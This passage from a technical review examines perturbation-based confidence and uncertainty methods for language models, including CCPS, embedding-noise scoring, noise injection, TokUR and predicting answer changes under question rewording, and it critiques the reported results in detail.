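Another method, self-consistency, samples several answers to the same question and uses the share that agree as the confidence score. It needs no labelled answers, but it has to run the model many times. CCPS had a higher AUROC than self-consistency in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The exception was Llama on MMLU-Pro, where self-consistency reached 68.7% and CCPS 67.9%.

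### Hidden-state probes that scored near chance

A probe is a classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared CCPS with two kinds. P(IK), named for "I know", is a single linear layer applied to the state at the end of the prompt. SAPLMA is a network with three hidden layers, applied to a state from the answer. If either probe works as well as CCPS, the perturbations are unnecessary.

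Both did badly across all models and tests, with an AUROC between 49.1% and 56.3% for P(IK) and between 49.3% and 50.6% for SAPLMA. These results are hard to accept at face value as evidence for CCPS, because for a multiple-choice question, the state at the end of the prompt is the same vector that CCPS perturbs. All 75 features are functions of that vector and the fixed matrix W, so the vector must contain all the information CCPS uses. Yet with Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU, CCPS reached 81.6% and P(IK) only 49.9%, so the probe's training failed to extract information that was in the vector.

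A linear layer can't compute entropy or a flip distance, which may explain part of the gap. Training may also contribute, because every method used the same learning rate, weight decay and number of steps, and these settings may not suit a probe with thousands of inputs. A comparison with a well-tuned probe would show whether the perturbation features provide information that a probe can't easily learn from the same labelled answers.

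### What the ablation isolates

An ablation removes part of a method to measure what that part contributes. Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran one by training three versions of the scorer with the same design. One received only the 12 features of the original state, another only the 63 features from the perturbation, and the third all 75. The table shows averages over the four models, in per cent.

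| Test | AUROC, original only | AUROC, perturbation only | AUROC, all | ECE, original only | ECE, perturbation only | ECE, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8 | 73.0 | 81.2 | 14.9 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 68.1 | 74.3 | 20.1 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Open-ended | 52.8 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 16.0 | 10.5 | 7.6 |

Adding the perturbation features to the original ones raises AUROC by about 15 points on average. The gain ranges from 22.7 points for Mistral on MMLU-Pro to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-32B on the same test, where the original features alone reach 77.7%. The perturbation features barely improve the ranking there, but they reduce ECE from 23.9% to 4.6%. Simply rescaling the scores might have achieved part of that reduction.

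Averaged over the four models, the perturbation-only version beats the original-only version by 9.2 points on MMLU, 5.7 on MMLU-Pro and 9.2 on open-ended questions, so its lead shows no clear trend with difficulty. Khanmohammadi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that perturbation features matter more on harder tasks. They cite Llama, where the lead grows from 6.7 points on MMLU to 12.7 on open-ended questions, but the same model's lead on MMLU-Pro is only 2.6 points.

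A more serious problem is that the original-only version did no better than guessing on open-ended questions, scoring 48.7% with Llama and 50.1% with Mistral. Its inputs include the log-probability, entropy and margin, which are all standard confidence measures. Srey and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 67% for entropy alone with the same Llama model, on other datasets and without any training. The original-only scorer may therefore have trained badly, which would exaggerate the contribution of the perturbations. The paper doesn't report the AUROC of the raw entropy, margin or log-probability on its own test questions, though this would need no training because each measure can rank the answers directly.

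The perturbation-only version also contains information about the original state. Its features include the average log-probability after the perturbation and the average drop, which add up to the original log-probability. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the response to a perturbation can predict without information about the original output.

The ablation also doesn't test the choice of direction. Comparing CCPS with a version that takes steps of the same length in random directions would show whether the gradient matters. Steps along the gradient are more likely to cause flips, but they may not be better at revealing wrong answers.

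### Which features the scorer relies on

To find out which features most affect the scores, Khanmohammadi and colleagues used SHAP, which splits the difference between one score and the average score into a contribution from each feature. Original entropy was consistently important, and higher entropy usually lowered the score. A larger margin after the perturbation and a larger flip distance often raised it. All three effects make sense if uncertain or fragile answers are more often wrong.

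The published charts show the correlation between each feature's value and its contribution. The correlation gives the direction of an effect but not its size, since a feature with a tiny contribution can still have a correlation close to 1.

In a second analysis, Khanmohammadi and colleagues retrained the multiple-choice scorer 75 times for each model, leaving out one feature each time, and ranked the features by the resulting loss of AUROC. On MMLU-Pro, original entropy was among the five least influential features. This is compatible with the first result, because a scorer can rely heavily on entropy when it is available and still get nearly the same information from other features when trained without it.

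On MMLU, the five most influential features were the mean and maximum of the flip indicator, the mean and standard deviation of the top logit after the perturbation, and the total drop in log-probability. On MMLU-Pro, they were the mean and maximum JS divergence, the mean cosine similarity of the logits, the standard deviation of the KL divergence, and the mean of the flip indicator. Khanmohammadi and colleagues suggest that on harder questions, the change in the whole distribution is more informative than whether the top token flips.

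The evidence for this is thin. The maximum of the flip indicator is 1 whenever its mean is above 0, so leaving out the maximum removes no information. Yet the maximum ranks among the most influential features on MMLU. Its apparent influence must come from one form being easier for the network to learn from, or from chance differences between training runs. The paper lists the top and bottom features but doesn't report how much performance was lost by leaving each one out, so readers can't tell whether the differences exceed the variation between training runs.

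Some of the rankings do fit the formulas. The standard deviation of the L2 distance between hidden states is among the least influential features on MMLU. The standard deviation of KL ranked in the top five on MMLU-Pro, and it is the only one of the four KL features that doesn't follow from the drop and the gradient's length.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the feature set as non-redundant because no single removal improved the results for every model and test. But removing a duplicate feature should leave the results roughly unchanged, so the lack of improvement doesn't rule out redundancy.

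For open-ended answers, they also tested which tokens matter by setting one token's features to zero at a time. Zeroing a content word, such as a noun or verb, changed the score by 0.016 to 0.039 on average, depending on the model. This was 46% to 77% more than for function words such as "the" or "of". The scorer gives somewhat more weight to the words that carry an answer's meaning, but sensitivity to a word doesn't show that the scorer uses it correctly.

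### New subjects and new models

A trained scorer is useful only if it still works on questions unlike those in its training data. The MMLU results already involve such a change, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues added a harder one with MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. On the multiple-choice version, CCPS had an ECE of 11.0% to 21.2%, compared with 4.2% to 4.6% on MMLU-Pro. Its AUROC was between 73.9% and 76.8% for three models but only 54.5% for Mistral, which had the best AUROC on MMLU. CCPS still beat Calibration-Tuning for every model, but a hospital using the Mistral scores would do little better than guessing which answers were correct.

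Calibration deteriorated more sharply when another group reran CCPS. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) used CCPS as a baseline for their own method on three 7-billion-parameter models. On MMLU questions held back from training, CCPS had an ECE between 7.4% and 8.4%, similar to the original results. They also tested it on four question sets not used in training.

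| Question set | Mistral 7B: CCPS / model's own probabilities | Qwen2.5 7B: CCPS / model's own probabilities | DeepSeek 7B: CCPS / model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 24.6 / 8.6 | 8.6 / 4.8 | 15.1 / 6.2 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 14.6 / 32.9 | 11.5 / 28.5 | 59.4 / 29.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 28.9 / 11.4 | 15.1 / 17.6 | 19.6 / 17.1 |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 34.6 / 20.2 | 22.6 / 5.1 | 40.9 / 13.1 |

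The values are ECE in per cent. In 9 of the 12 cases, CCPS was worse calibrated than the model's own probabilities for the answer options. The original training data included ARC, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA, and this wider mix of questions may partly explain CCPS's good results on MMLU. Miao and colleagues don't report AUROC, so CCPS may still have ranked the answers well in these tests.

It is also unclear how closely their version matches the original. In their introduction, they correctly describe CCPS as a measure of stability under perturbations. But in their list of baselines, they call it "Contrastive Confidence Probing and Steering" and describe it as contrastive learning on activations from correct and incorrect answers. CCPS doesn't steer the model, and its contrastive stage uses the 75 features instead of raw activations.

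Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, who developed CCPS, have since published a comparison that is less favourable to it. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) tested eight confidence methods on five models that answer questions about images. All the trained methods learned from 20,000 questions about everyday photographs. The 30,514 test questions included more questions of this kind, as well as questions about medical images and financial charts, and college-level problems.

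| Method | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| BICR, the paper's new method | 78.6 | 7.1 |
| P(IK) | 76.6 | 9.3 |
| InternalInspector, a probe of all layers | 74.9 | 8.3 |
| SAPLMA | 72.9 | 12.2 |
| CCPS | 63.1 | 15.3 |
| Prompt ensembles | 60.0 | 18.5 |

The hidden-state probes that scored near chance in the first paper now ranked answers much better than CCPS. On Qwen3-VL-8B, CCPS had an AUROC of 44.9%, slightly worse than guessing. Its best AUROC was 72.9%, on LLaVA-NeXT-13B.

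Tuning explains part of the reversal. P(IK) was now a network with several layers, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each model, while CCPS kept its published design. But SAPLMA also kept its published design, apart from a change in the text it processes, and still beat CCPS by almost 10 points. The new results show that probes don't always perform near chance, and that the advantage of CCPS over probes doesn't extend to these models. They don't directly overturn the results in the first paper, which used different models and questions.

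BICR also uses a perturbation, but only during training. It replaces the image with a black rectangle and teaches a probe to give correct answers a higher score when the real image is present. BICR beat P(IK), a probe with the same range of designs and the same tuning budget, by 2.1 points of AUROC. This gain is much smaller than the 15 points in the CCPS ablation, though the two methods use different perturbations. A perturbation may improve on a well-tuned probe by less than the ablation suggests.

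The prompt ensemble in *Grounded or Guessing?* averages the probabilities that a model gives to its answers to the original question and ten paraphrases. It had the weakest result in the table, with an AUROC of only 43.4% for one model. But the average doesn't measure whether the eleven answers agree. A model that gives a different answer to each paraphrase, each with high probability, still receives a high score. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether agreement between answers indicates correctness.

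It is still unknown whether a trained CCPS scorer gives similar scores to paraphrases of the same question. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used one wording per question and applied each scorer only to the model its training data came from. Fine-tuning that model could make the scorer unreliable even if few answers change. For example, if fine-tuning doubled W and halved h, the answers would stay the same but the scorer would receive different features. Anyone who fine-tunes a model would need to check the scorer on newly graded answers, and probably retrain it.

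## Perturbing embeddings, activations and weights

CCPS perturbs only the final hidden state, so it can't detect fragility in the computation that produced that state. To test that computation, a researcher has to perturb the model earlier, in the token embeddings, the activations passed between layers, or the weights.

An early change passes through the remaining layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, in proportions that depend on the activations. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then applies a nonlinear function at each position. Both add their results to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. The formulas for the output layer describe the effect of the change Δh that reaches the final hidden state, but no simple formula gives Δh itself. Derivatives give a good estimate of Δh when the perturbation is tiny, but the researcher has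 to run the model again for a larger one.

The change can also spread to later positions. Perturbing a token's embedding can affect the prediction at every later position, whereas perturbing its final hidden state does not affect the other predictions in a fixed text.

### Activation plateaus

Perturbing an early layer's activations often has little effect on the output until the perturbation reaches a certain size. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small in random directions without changing their length. The KL divergence of the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, where an activation has moved by 68% of its own length and has a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the original. They call the flat region around an activation a plateau. They found no plateau around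 randomly generated vectors, and Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found none around artificial activations built from a sparse autoencoder's directions.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, blended real activations from two prompts after the first layer, in 50 proportions, and measured how far the last layer's output moved. In one pair, the first prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the second ended in "in" instead of "very". As the blend shifted from one prompt to the other in Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. For two prompts with similar meanings, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output moved almost in proportion to the blend. Across 1,000 pairs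 of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and in models with more training, and untrained models had no jumps.

A sharp jump can build up over several layers without a sharp boundary in any one of them. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that the jump in GPT-2 Large sharpens with each layer between the perturbation and the measurement. When they froze the MLP outputs at their average over the whole blend, the plateaus disappeared, while freezing the attention outputs had little effect.

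A simple function shows how this can happen. Let each layer replace a number x between 0 and 1 with 3x² - 2x³, which moves x towards whichever end is nearer. One layer changes 0.4 to 0.352 and 0.6 to 0.648. After five layers, the two numbers are 0.028 and 0.972.

The same function shows that stability on a plateau can be measured by the slope at the current point or by the distance to the edge. At a starting value of 0.3, the slope after five layers is only 0.005, so a tiny perturbation has almost no effect, but a step of 0.3 takes the output from nearly 0 to 0.97. Testing with tiny noise therefore measures the slope and may miss a nearby edge.

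*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) measures the distance instead. Its plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that moves the activations near the end of the model by more than a set amount. This angle resembles the flip distance, but exceeding that amount doesn't necessarily change the top token.

The angle needed to break the plateau depends on the direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim constructed directions for concepts such as gender from the average difference between pairs like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then compared rotations towards one concept with rotations towards a mixture of two. By their fitted formula, a rotation towards an equal mixture of two equally sensitive concepts has to go about 6% further than a rotation towards either one alone, while mixing two random directions makes almost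 no difference. The pattern held in six models, but the effect is small. Individual directions can differ much more. When they measured the response by KL divergence, the most sensitive direction was up to about 70 times as responsive as the least sensitive one, so random noise can miss a direction that would change the answer.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) examined four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the layers compress the space around real activations and stretch the space between them, which creates a barrier. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance usually had no barrier between them, and barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of at least 0.938. Crossing a barrier can change the model's behaviour. Moving an activation across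 a barrier at a single token position made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse a harmless request.

They interpret these results as error correction, in which later layers repair small deviations. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a related effect in which neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open-source model families. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that plateaus may instead reflect general robustness that models learn in training.

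Under either explanation, a model processing ordinary text normally survives a small perturbation, so survival alone is weak evidence about a particular answer. A useful score has to compare sensitivity across answers or tokens.

### Noise on every token embedding

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, compare tokens within one response, to find where its reasoning is likely to go wrong. They keep the written response fixed and add independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation σ of 0.001, to every number in every token embedding, including those of the question. They then run the model to get a new log-probability for each token of the response. After 20 such runs, the score of token x_t is the variance of its log-probability:

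score(x_t) = Var[ln p(x_t | noisy embeddings of the preceding tokens)]

One run scores every token in the response, because each prediction depends only on the text before it.

For small noise, the score has a simple approximation. Let g be the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to all the preceding embeddings. A noise vector ε changes the log-probability by about g · ε, and the variance of that product is

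score(x_t) ≈ σ² |g|²

The method therefore measures slope, not the distance to the edge of a plateau. The embeddings affect the token only through the final hidden state, so g contains the factor 1 - p_t from the gradient at that state. A token with a probability close to 1 usually gets a score near zero, even if it is wrong.

Under the same approximation, random noise lowers the log-probability by at least c with probability Φ(-c / √score), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability of a drop of 0.1 or more is about 2% if √score is 0.05 and 16% if √score is 0.1.

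A second version replaces the random noise with one gradient step. Wen and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the response and find the gradient of this total. They change every number in the embeddings by 0.0001, up or down, whichever lowers the total. Each token's score is the drop in its log-probability. A token scores high if the changes that make it less likely also make the rest of the response less likely.

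Their main example is a logic problem about football players who swap positions. Llama 3.1 8B correctly wrote that Alice was the right midfielder and that Alice and Claire then traded positions, but it wrongly gave Claire's new position as "left midfielder". Later it began its final sentence with "At". The table shows one noisy run, including the alternatives at each point.

| Position | Token | Original probability | Perturbed probability | Log-probability drop |
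|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of final sentence | At | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.016 |
| Start of final sentence | After | 0.222 | 0.219 | 0.014 |
| Start of final sentence | Now | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.017 |
| Claire's position | left | 0.773 | 0.696 | 0.105 |
| Claire's position | right | 0.222 | 0.295 | -0.284 |

"At" is improbable only because the sentence could begin in several ways, and all three openings lead to the same answer. The noise barely affects the choice of opening, but it shifts probability from "left" to the correct word, "right". The drop for "left" is more than six times the drop for "At", even though the factor 1 - p_t is about three times as large for "At". A method that looks for improbable tokens would flag "At" and miss "left", and the flip indicator would be 0 at both positions because "left" remains the top token.

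### Locating the first wrong step

To test the scores, Wen and colleagues collected 300 responses with reasoning errors for each combination of three models and two kinds of problem. The maths problems came from MATH, a set of competition questions, and the logic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong sentence in each response, and a human inspector agreed with it in 93.9% of 180 cases. Each method flagged the highest-scoring 10% of sentences in each response, with a minimum of one. The perturbation methods scored each sentence by its highest-scoring token.

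The table gives the share of responses in which the first wrong sentence was flagged. CCP is a probability-based method that discounts alternatives with the same meaning. TokUR (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) perturbs weights.

| Method | Llama 8B, maths | Qwen 7B, maths | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 8B, logic | Qwen 7B, logic | Mistral 7B, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
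| Random noise | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| TokUR | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| CCP | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Entropy | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

In a long response, flagging 10% of sentences at random would find the error about 10% of the time. The gradient step found the error three to four times as often, but missed more than half of the errors. Its lead narrowed when each method could flag 20% of sentences. For Qwen on maths at that limit, it found 52% of the errors and CCP found 50%.

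Every response in this test contained an error, so the test did not measure how well a score detects whether a response has a mistake, only how well it locates one. Wen and colleagues warn that scores from different questions may not be comparable. They suggest using another method to identify doubtful responses, then using theirs to find where the errors might be.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gradient step found the first error in 32% of responses from gpt-oss-20b and 36% from Qwen3.5-27B, both stronger models. Random noise found it in 26% and 29%, and CCP in 23% and 30%. Each figure comes from only 100 responses and has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so these results are weaker evidence that perturbation beats the probability-based methods.

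Both versions miss some confident errors. In one case, Qwen correctly wrote that the tractor was the second oldest vehicle, then wrongly inferred that it was the second newest. The first wrong token scored higher than its neighbours, but harmless words elsewhere, such as "ranking", scored even higher.

### Correct steps that fail when regenerated

In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues tested whether the scores predict change in steps that are correct. They used responses that had no wrong steps, but only for questions on which the model's sampled answers often disagreed. For each flagged sentence, they returned to the text just before it and had the model write the next sentence ten times, without any perturbation. GPT-5.6 judged how many of the ten contained an error. In one response, the model had correctly written the number 34, but sometimes produced 32 or 38 when it wrote the sentence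 again.

For each response, they recorded the highest failure rate among the flagged sentences. With 10% of sentences flagged, this rate averaged 31% for the gradient step, 27% for random noise, and 23% for both TokUR and entropy for Llama on maths. For Qwen on maths, it averaged 22% and 21% for the two embedding methods and 14% for the other two. Sensitivity to embedding noise therefore predicts some changes under ordinary sampling, though the differences are modest and the margin of error is about 5 points.

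Wen and colleagues also tried using the flags to correct answers. When a response looked doubtful, GPT-5.6 reviewed the flagged sentences and the original model revised its work. On 100 precalculus questions, Llama's accuracy was 43% with majority voting, 44% with review of sentences flagged by entropy, and 51% with review of those flagged by the gradient step. Much of the gain over voting comes from the stronger model's help, but every flagging method used the same reviewer, so the gap between 44% and 51% reflects which sentences were reviewed.

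### Weaker results on facts

The embedding methods did badly at finding false claims in celebrity biographies. Their AUROC was between 0.576 and 0.678 across the three models. Graph Uncertainty, which samples several responses and checks whether each claim recurs, reached 0.778 to 0.887. For Qwen and Mistral, both embedding methods did worse than every other method compared.

Wen and colleagues suggest that invented facts often have little connection to the preceding text. The gradient g measures how strongly a token depends on that text. If a false date of birth comes mostly from the model's weights, noise in the prompt may hardly change it, but a second sample may still produce a different date. This explanation is plausible but untested. If correct, it would also be a reason to perturb the model's internal computation instead of the text.

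### Noise injection as sampling over models

Several methods do this and justify it with a Bayesian argument. Many slightly different sets of weights would fit the training data about equally well. The posterior is the probability distribution over these weights, given the data. If plausible models give different answers to a question, the training data don't determine the answer.

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) approximate this by adding noise to MLP activations. For each answer, they draw one noise vector, with every entry between 0 and a small maximum, and add that same vector at every token in roughly the top third of the layers. This has about the same effect as changing the MLPs' bias terms, so each vector defines a slightly different model.

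They generate ten answers in this way and compute the entropy of the final answers. If seven of the answers are "3" and the other three are "4", the entropy is 0.61 nats, and if all ten agree, it is zero. High entropy suggests that the most common answer is wrong.

In a case study with Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, this entropy had an AUROC of 71.56% with ordinary sampling and 76.14% with added noise. The accuracy of the majority answer rose only slightly, from 23.64% to 24.09%. Across six models, noise raised AUROC by 2.1 to 6.7 points on GSM8K, 1.0 to 3.0 points on commonsense questions and 0.0 to 1.9 points on the factual questions in TriviaQA. Like the embedding methods, noise injection helped least with facts. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues suggest that uncertainty has more steps over which to accumulate in a chain of reasoning.

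The extra randomness alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 without noise brought no further improvement, while adding noise at 0.8 did. The gain also depends on the size of the noise, which was chosen separately for each model and dataset in the main results, using questions with known answers. With one setting per model, the gain for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K was 3.4 points instead of 6.2.

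Using the same noise vector in every layer also worked better than drawing a new one for each layer, with an AUROC of 82.7% compared with 80.2% for Llama-3.2-3B. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues attribute this to independent noise partly cancelling out. Because shared noise doesn't cancel in this way, it is also a larger perturbation. Over nine layers, the random parts of independent vectors would add up to about three times the size of one vector's random part, while those of a shared vector would add up to nine times that size. Some of the advantage could therefore come from the larger perturbation.

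### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in TokUR

Perturbed models also let us calculate the two kinds of uncertainty introduced earlier. In Bayesian terms, aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain if we knew the weights exactly, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which weights are right.

Suppose M perturbed copies of a model give the output distributions p⁽¹⁾, ..., p⁽ᴹ⁾ for the next token, and p̄ is their average. Then

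total = H(p̄)

aleatoric = (1/M) Σ_m H(p⁽ᵐ⁾)

epistemic = total - aleatoric

where H is entropy. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the next token and the choice of copy. With two copies, it is exactly the JS divergence between their outputs.

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
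| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average distribution, but only in the second do the copies disagree.

TokUR makes its copies by adding Gaussian noise to the query and key matrices, which determine how much each position attends to the others. The noise is low-rank and changes each matrix's output only along the few directions in which that output is typically strongest. The original model writes the answer, and the copies only assign probabilities to its tokens. The answer's score is the sum of its token scores.

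On 500 MATH problems with Llama 3.2 1B, TokUR's total and aleatoric uncertainties both had an AUROC of 80.6%, and its epistemic uncertainty had an AUROC of 79.7%. The best baseline, DeepConf, reached 71.8%. On GSM8K, DeepConf was slightly ahead of TokUR for both Llama models. The three uncertainties perform almost equally well on maths, so these results don't show that separating them is useful.

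On the biographies, aleatoric uncertainty predicted accuracy better than epistemic uncertainty did. Zhang, Shi and colleagues kept the half of the responses with the lowest uncertainty and measured the share of facts that were correct. The share was 52.4% without selection, 61.5% when they selected by aleatoric uncertainty, and 45.3% when they selected by epistemic uncertainty. This is unexpected, because epistemic uncertainty should predict false claims better if it measures gaps in the model's knowledge.

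Length may explain some of these results. Because TokUR adds up the scores of all tokens, a longer answer tends to get a higher score even if each token is equally certain. Harder maths problems often need longer solutions, and longer biographies contain more claims that could be false. Comparing answers of similar length would show how much these results depend on the perturbation.

### When noise can stand in for a posterior

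Random noise approximates a posterior only under strong conditions. The perturbed models must fit the training data about as well as the original, so the noise should be small for weights that the data determine closely and large for the others. Suppose the data determine one weight to within a standard deviation of 0.1 and another only to within 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on both would often give the first weight values that fit the data badly, and would explore too little of the second weight's range. Neither method measures how closely the data determine each weight.

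The overall size of the noise must also reflect the data. For small noise, doubling the standard deviation roughly quadruples the epistemic uncertainty, although the model's knowledge stays the same. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues choose the size that best detects wrong answers. This is sensible for a detector, but it doesn't estimate the width of a posterior. Their noise also only raises activations, so the trained model lies at the edge of the distribution instead of its centre. This matters little in practice, since noise centred on zero improved AUROC nearly as much.

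Both methods treat most weights as exactly known. TokUR perturbs only attention weights, and noise injection corresponds to perturbing only MLP biases. A gap in the model's knowledge that affects other weights may not show up as disagreement.

TokUR also assumes a new draw of the weights for every token, whereas a plausible model would generate the whole answer with the same weights, so TokUR can count the same uncertainty repeatedly. With two perturbed copies of the model, a whole answer can provide at most ln 2 nats of information about which copy generated it, but TokUR's sum over tokens has no such limit. Noise injection avoids this problem by using one noise vector for the whole answer.

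The scores can still rank answers well when these conditions fail, but calling them "epistemic uncertainty" is justified only to the extent that the conditions hold.

### Cost and access

The methods differ mainly in whether they score an existing answer or generate new ones. Wen and colleagues timed theirs with Llama 3.1 8B on one Nvidia GH200 chip, where generating a response took 12.79 seconds on average. Scoring the response in twenty runs with random noise took another 0.90 seconds, or 7%. The gradient version added only 0.28 seconds to the generation time, or 2%, but needed about 3 GB of extra memory. Scoring is fast because the model can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, but must generate new tokens one at a time.

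| Method | Access needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| CCPS | Final hidden states and output matrix | Multiplications by the output matrix, plus a small trained network |
| Random embedding noise | Embeddings and token probabilities | 20 scoring passes |
| Gradient step on embeddings | Embeddings and gradients | One backward and one forward pass |
| TokUR | Attention weights | One scoring pass per perturbed copy |
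| MLP noise injection | Activations during generation | Ten complete answers |
| Comparing sampled answers | Text output only | Several complete answers |

Adding noise to the activations takes almost no time. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues noticed no delay compared with ordinary sampling, and a computer can generate the ten answers in parallel. Noise injection therefore improves on repeated sampling with little extra computation, but someone who normally generates one answer would have to generate nine more.

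CCPS needs thousands of answers marked right or wrong to train its scorer. The other methods need no training, though choosing a good noise size may take some marked answers. Adapting a method to a new model can also take work. Wen and colleagues left TokUR out of their GPQA test because its weight perturbation would have needed separate code for gpt-oss and Qwen3.5.

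## Predicting changed answers when the prompt or the model changes

Most of the perturbations so far were small vectors that a researcher added inside the model. In ordinary use, a user might reword the question, or a company might compress the model to run it on cheaper hardware. The aim is then to predict whether the answer will change.

Researchers study changed answers in two ways. Forecasting uses the margin, the entropy or a hidden state from the original run alone to estimate whether an untried change would alter the answer. Diagnosis compares the original run with the changed run. It can show which internal differences go with a changed answer, and the changed run can also serve as evidence about whether the original answer was right. Diagnosis can't save the work of doing the changed run, which already shows whether the answer changed. An AUROC from a diagnosis is weak evidence of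 how well anyone could forecast.

### Rewording multiple-choice questions

Hu and colleagues tested predictors of both kinds. They used 500 MMLU questions and six rewrites of each from an existing collection. Three types of rewrite change the sentence structure, such as from "Ann left" to "It was Ann who left", and three add irrelevant or redundant material. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly and then failed on 193 of their 2,394 rewrites, or 8.1%. Gemma 4 31B failed on 185 of 2,568, or 7.2%. The study counts only changes from right to wrong, so it leaves out every question that the model first got wrong.

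The main predictor is a logistic regression with three inputs:

M = logit of the correct option - highest logit of a wrong option

D = |h'_a - h_a|

G = |h'_b - h_b| / D

M comes from the original run alone. In D and G, h and h' are the hidden states at the last prompt token for the original and the reworded question. The letters a and b stand for two layers (52 and 54 of 64 in Qwen, 38 and 45 of 60 in Gemma). D is how far the rewording has moved the hidden state by layer a, and G, the gain, is how much that distance grows between layers a and b. The predicted risk falls with M and rises with D and G. To test each type of rewrite, the researchers trained the regression on the other five types and used test questions that did not appear in the training data in any wording.

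| Predictor | Needs the reworded run | Qwen, MMLU | Gemma, MMLU | Qwen, ReClor | Gemma, ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | No | 0.869 | 0.787 | 0.956 | - |
| First-order estimate | Yes | 0.683 | - | - | - |
| M, D and G | Yes | 0.953 | 0.910 | 0.926 | 0.934 |
| M and the distances at both layers | Yes | - | 0.911 | 0.978 | 0.969 |

The values are AUROCs for predicting a failure, and the first row gives the forecasting result. M is defined using the correct answer, but for a question the model got right, it equals the margin between the model's top two options, which anyone can compute without an answer key. However, the study tested only correct answers, and a user doesn't know whether a given answer is correct.

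D and G improve prediction a good deal on MMLU, but they require running the reworded question through 54 of Qwen's 64 layers. Running the last ten to get the actual answer would take little more compute. The AUROC of 0.953 is also slightly inflated, because Hu and colleagues chose the layers using results on the same questions. The AUROC was 0.877 when measurements ended at layer 48 and 0.916 when they ended at layer 56.

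The first-order estimate applies the idea of a flip distance halfway through the network. Let m_j be the correct option's lead over option j, and g_j the gradient of that lead at the layer-32 hidden state. If the rewording moves the state by δ, the predicted fraction of the lead that disappears is

R = max over j of (-g_j · δ) / m_j

and a value above 1 predicts a failure. Almost no rewrite reached 1, although 8% of them failed. As a ranking, R did worse than the margin in its own denominator. With half the network still to run, and with changes at earlier token positions left out, a straight-line estimate at one position is evidently too crude. Near the output the picture changes. In a later test on 601 rewrites, adding the gradient-based estimate at layer 54 to the three inputs gave an AUROC of 1.000. Only 14 of those rewrites failed, and at that depth the estimate comes close to computing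 the reworded answer itself.

D and G carry information about the particular rewording, not only about how hard the question is. For 92 questions, Qwen failed on some rewrites and succeeded on others, which gives 625 pairs of a failed and a successful rewrite of the same question. The margin is the same for both rewrites in a pair, so it can't distinguish them. The failed rewrite had the larger D in 68.0% of pairs, the larger G in 77.8%, and the larger sum of the two (after standardising) in 81.4%. The type of rewrite alone identified the failed one in 62.1% of pairs.

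Some of the rewrites may not have kept the original meaning. An AI-assisted audit of 600 of them rejected every rewrite that changed the sentence structure and 39 of the 100 that added a red herring, so some "failures" may be reasonable answers to a different question. The AUROC was about the same on the accepted rewrites (0.953) as on the rejected ones (0.961), so the ranking doesn't seem to depend on whether the meaning was kept. False alarms are still common despite the high AUROC, because failures are rare. The average precision on the audited rewrites was 0.593, so about four in ten flagged rewrites were harmless, averaged over cut-offs.

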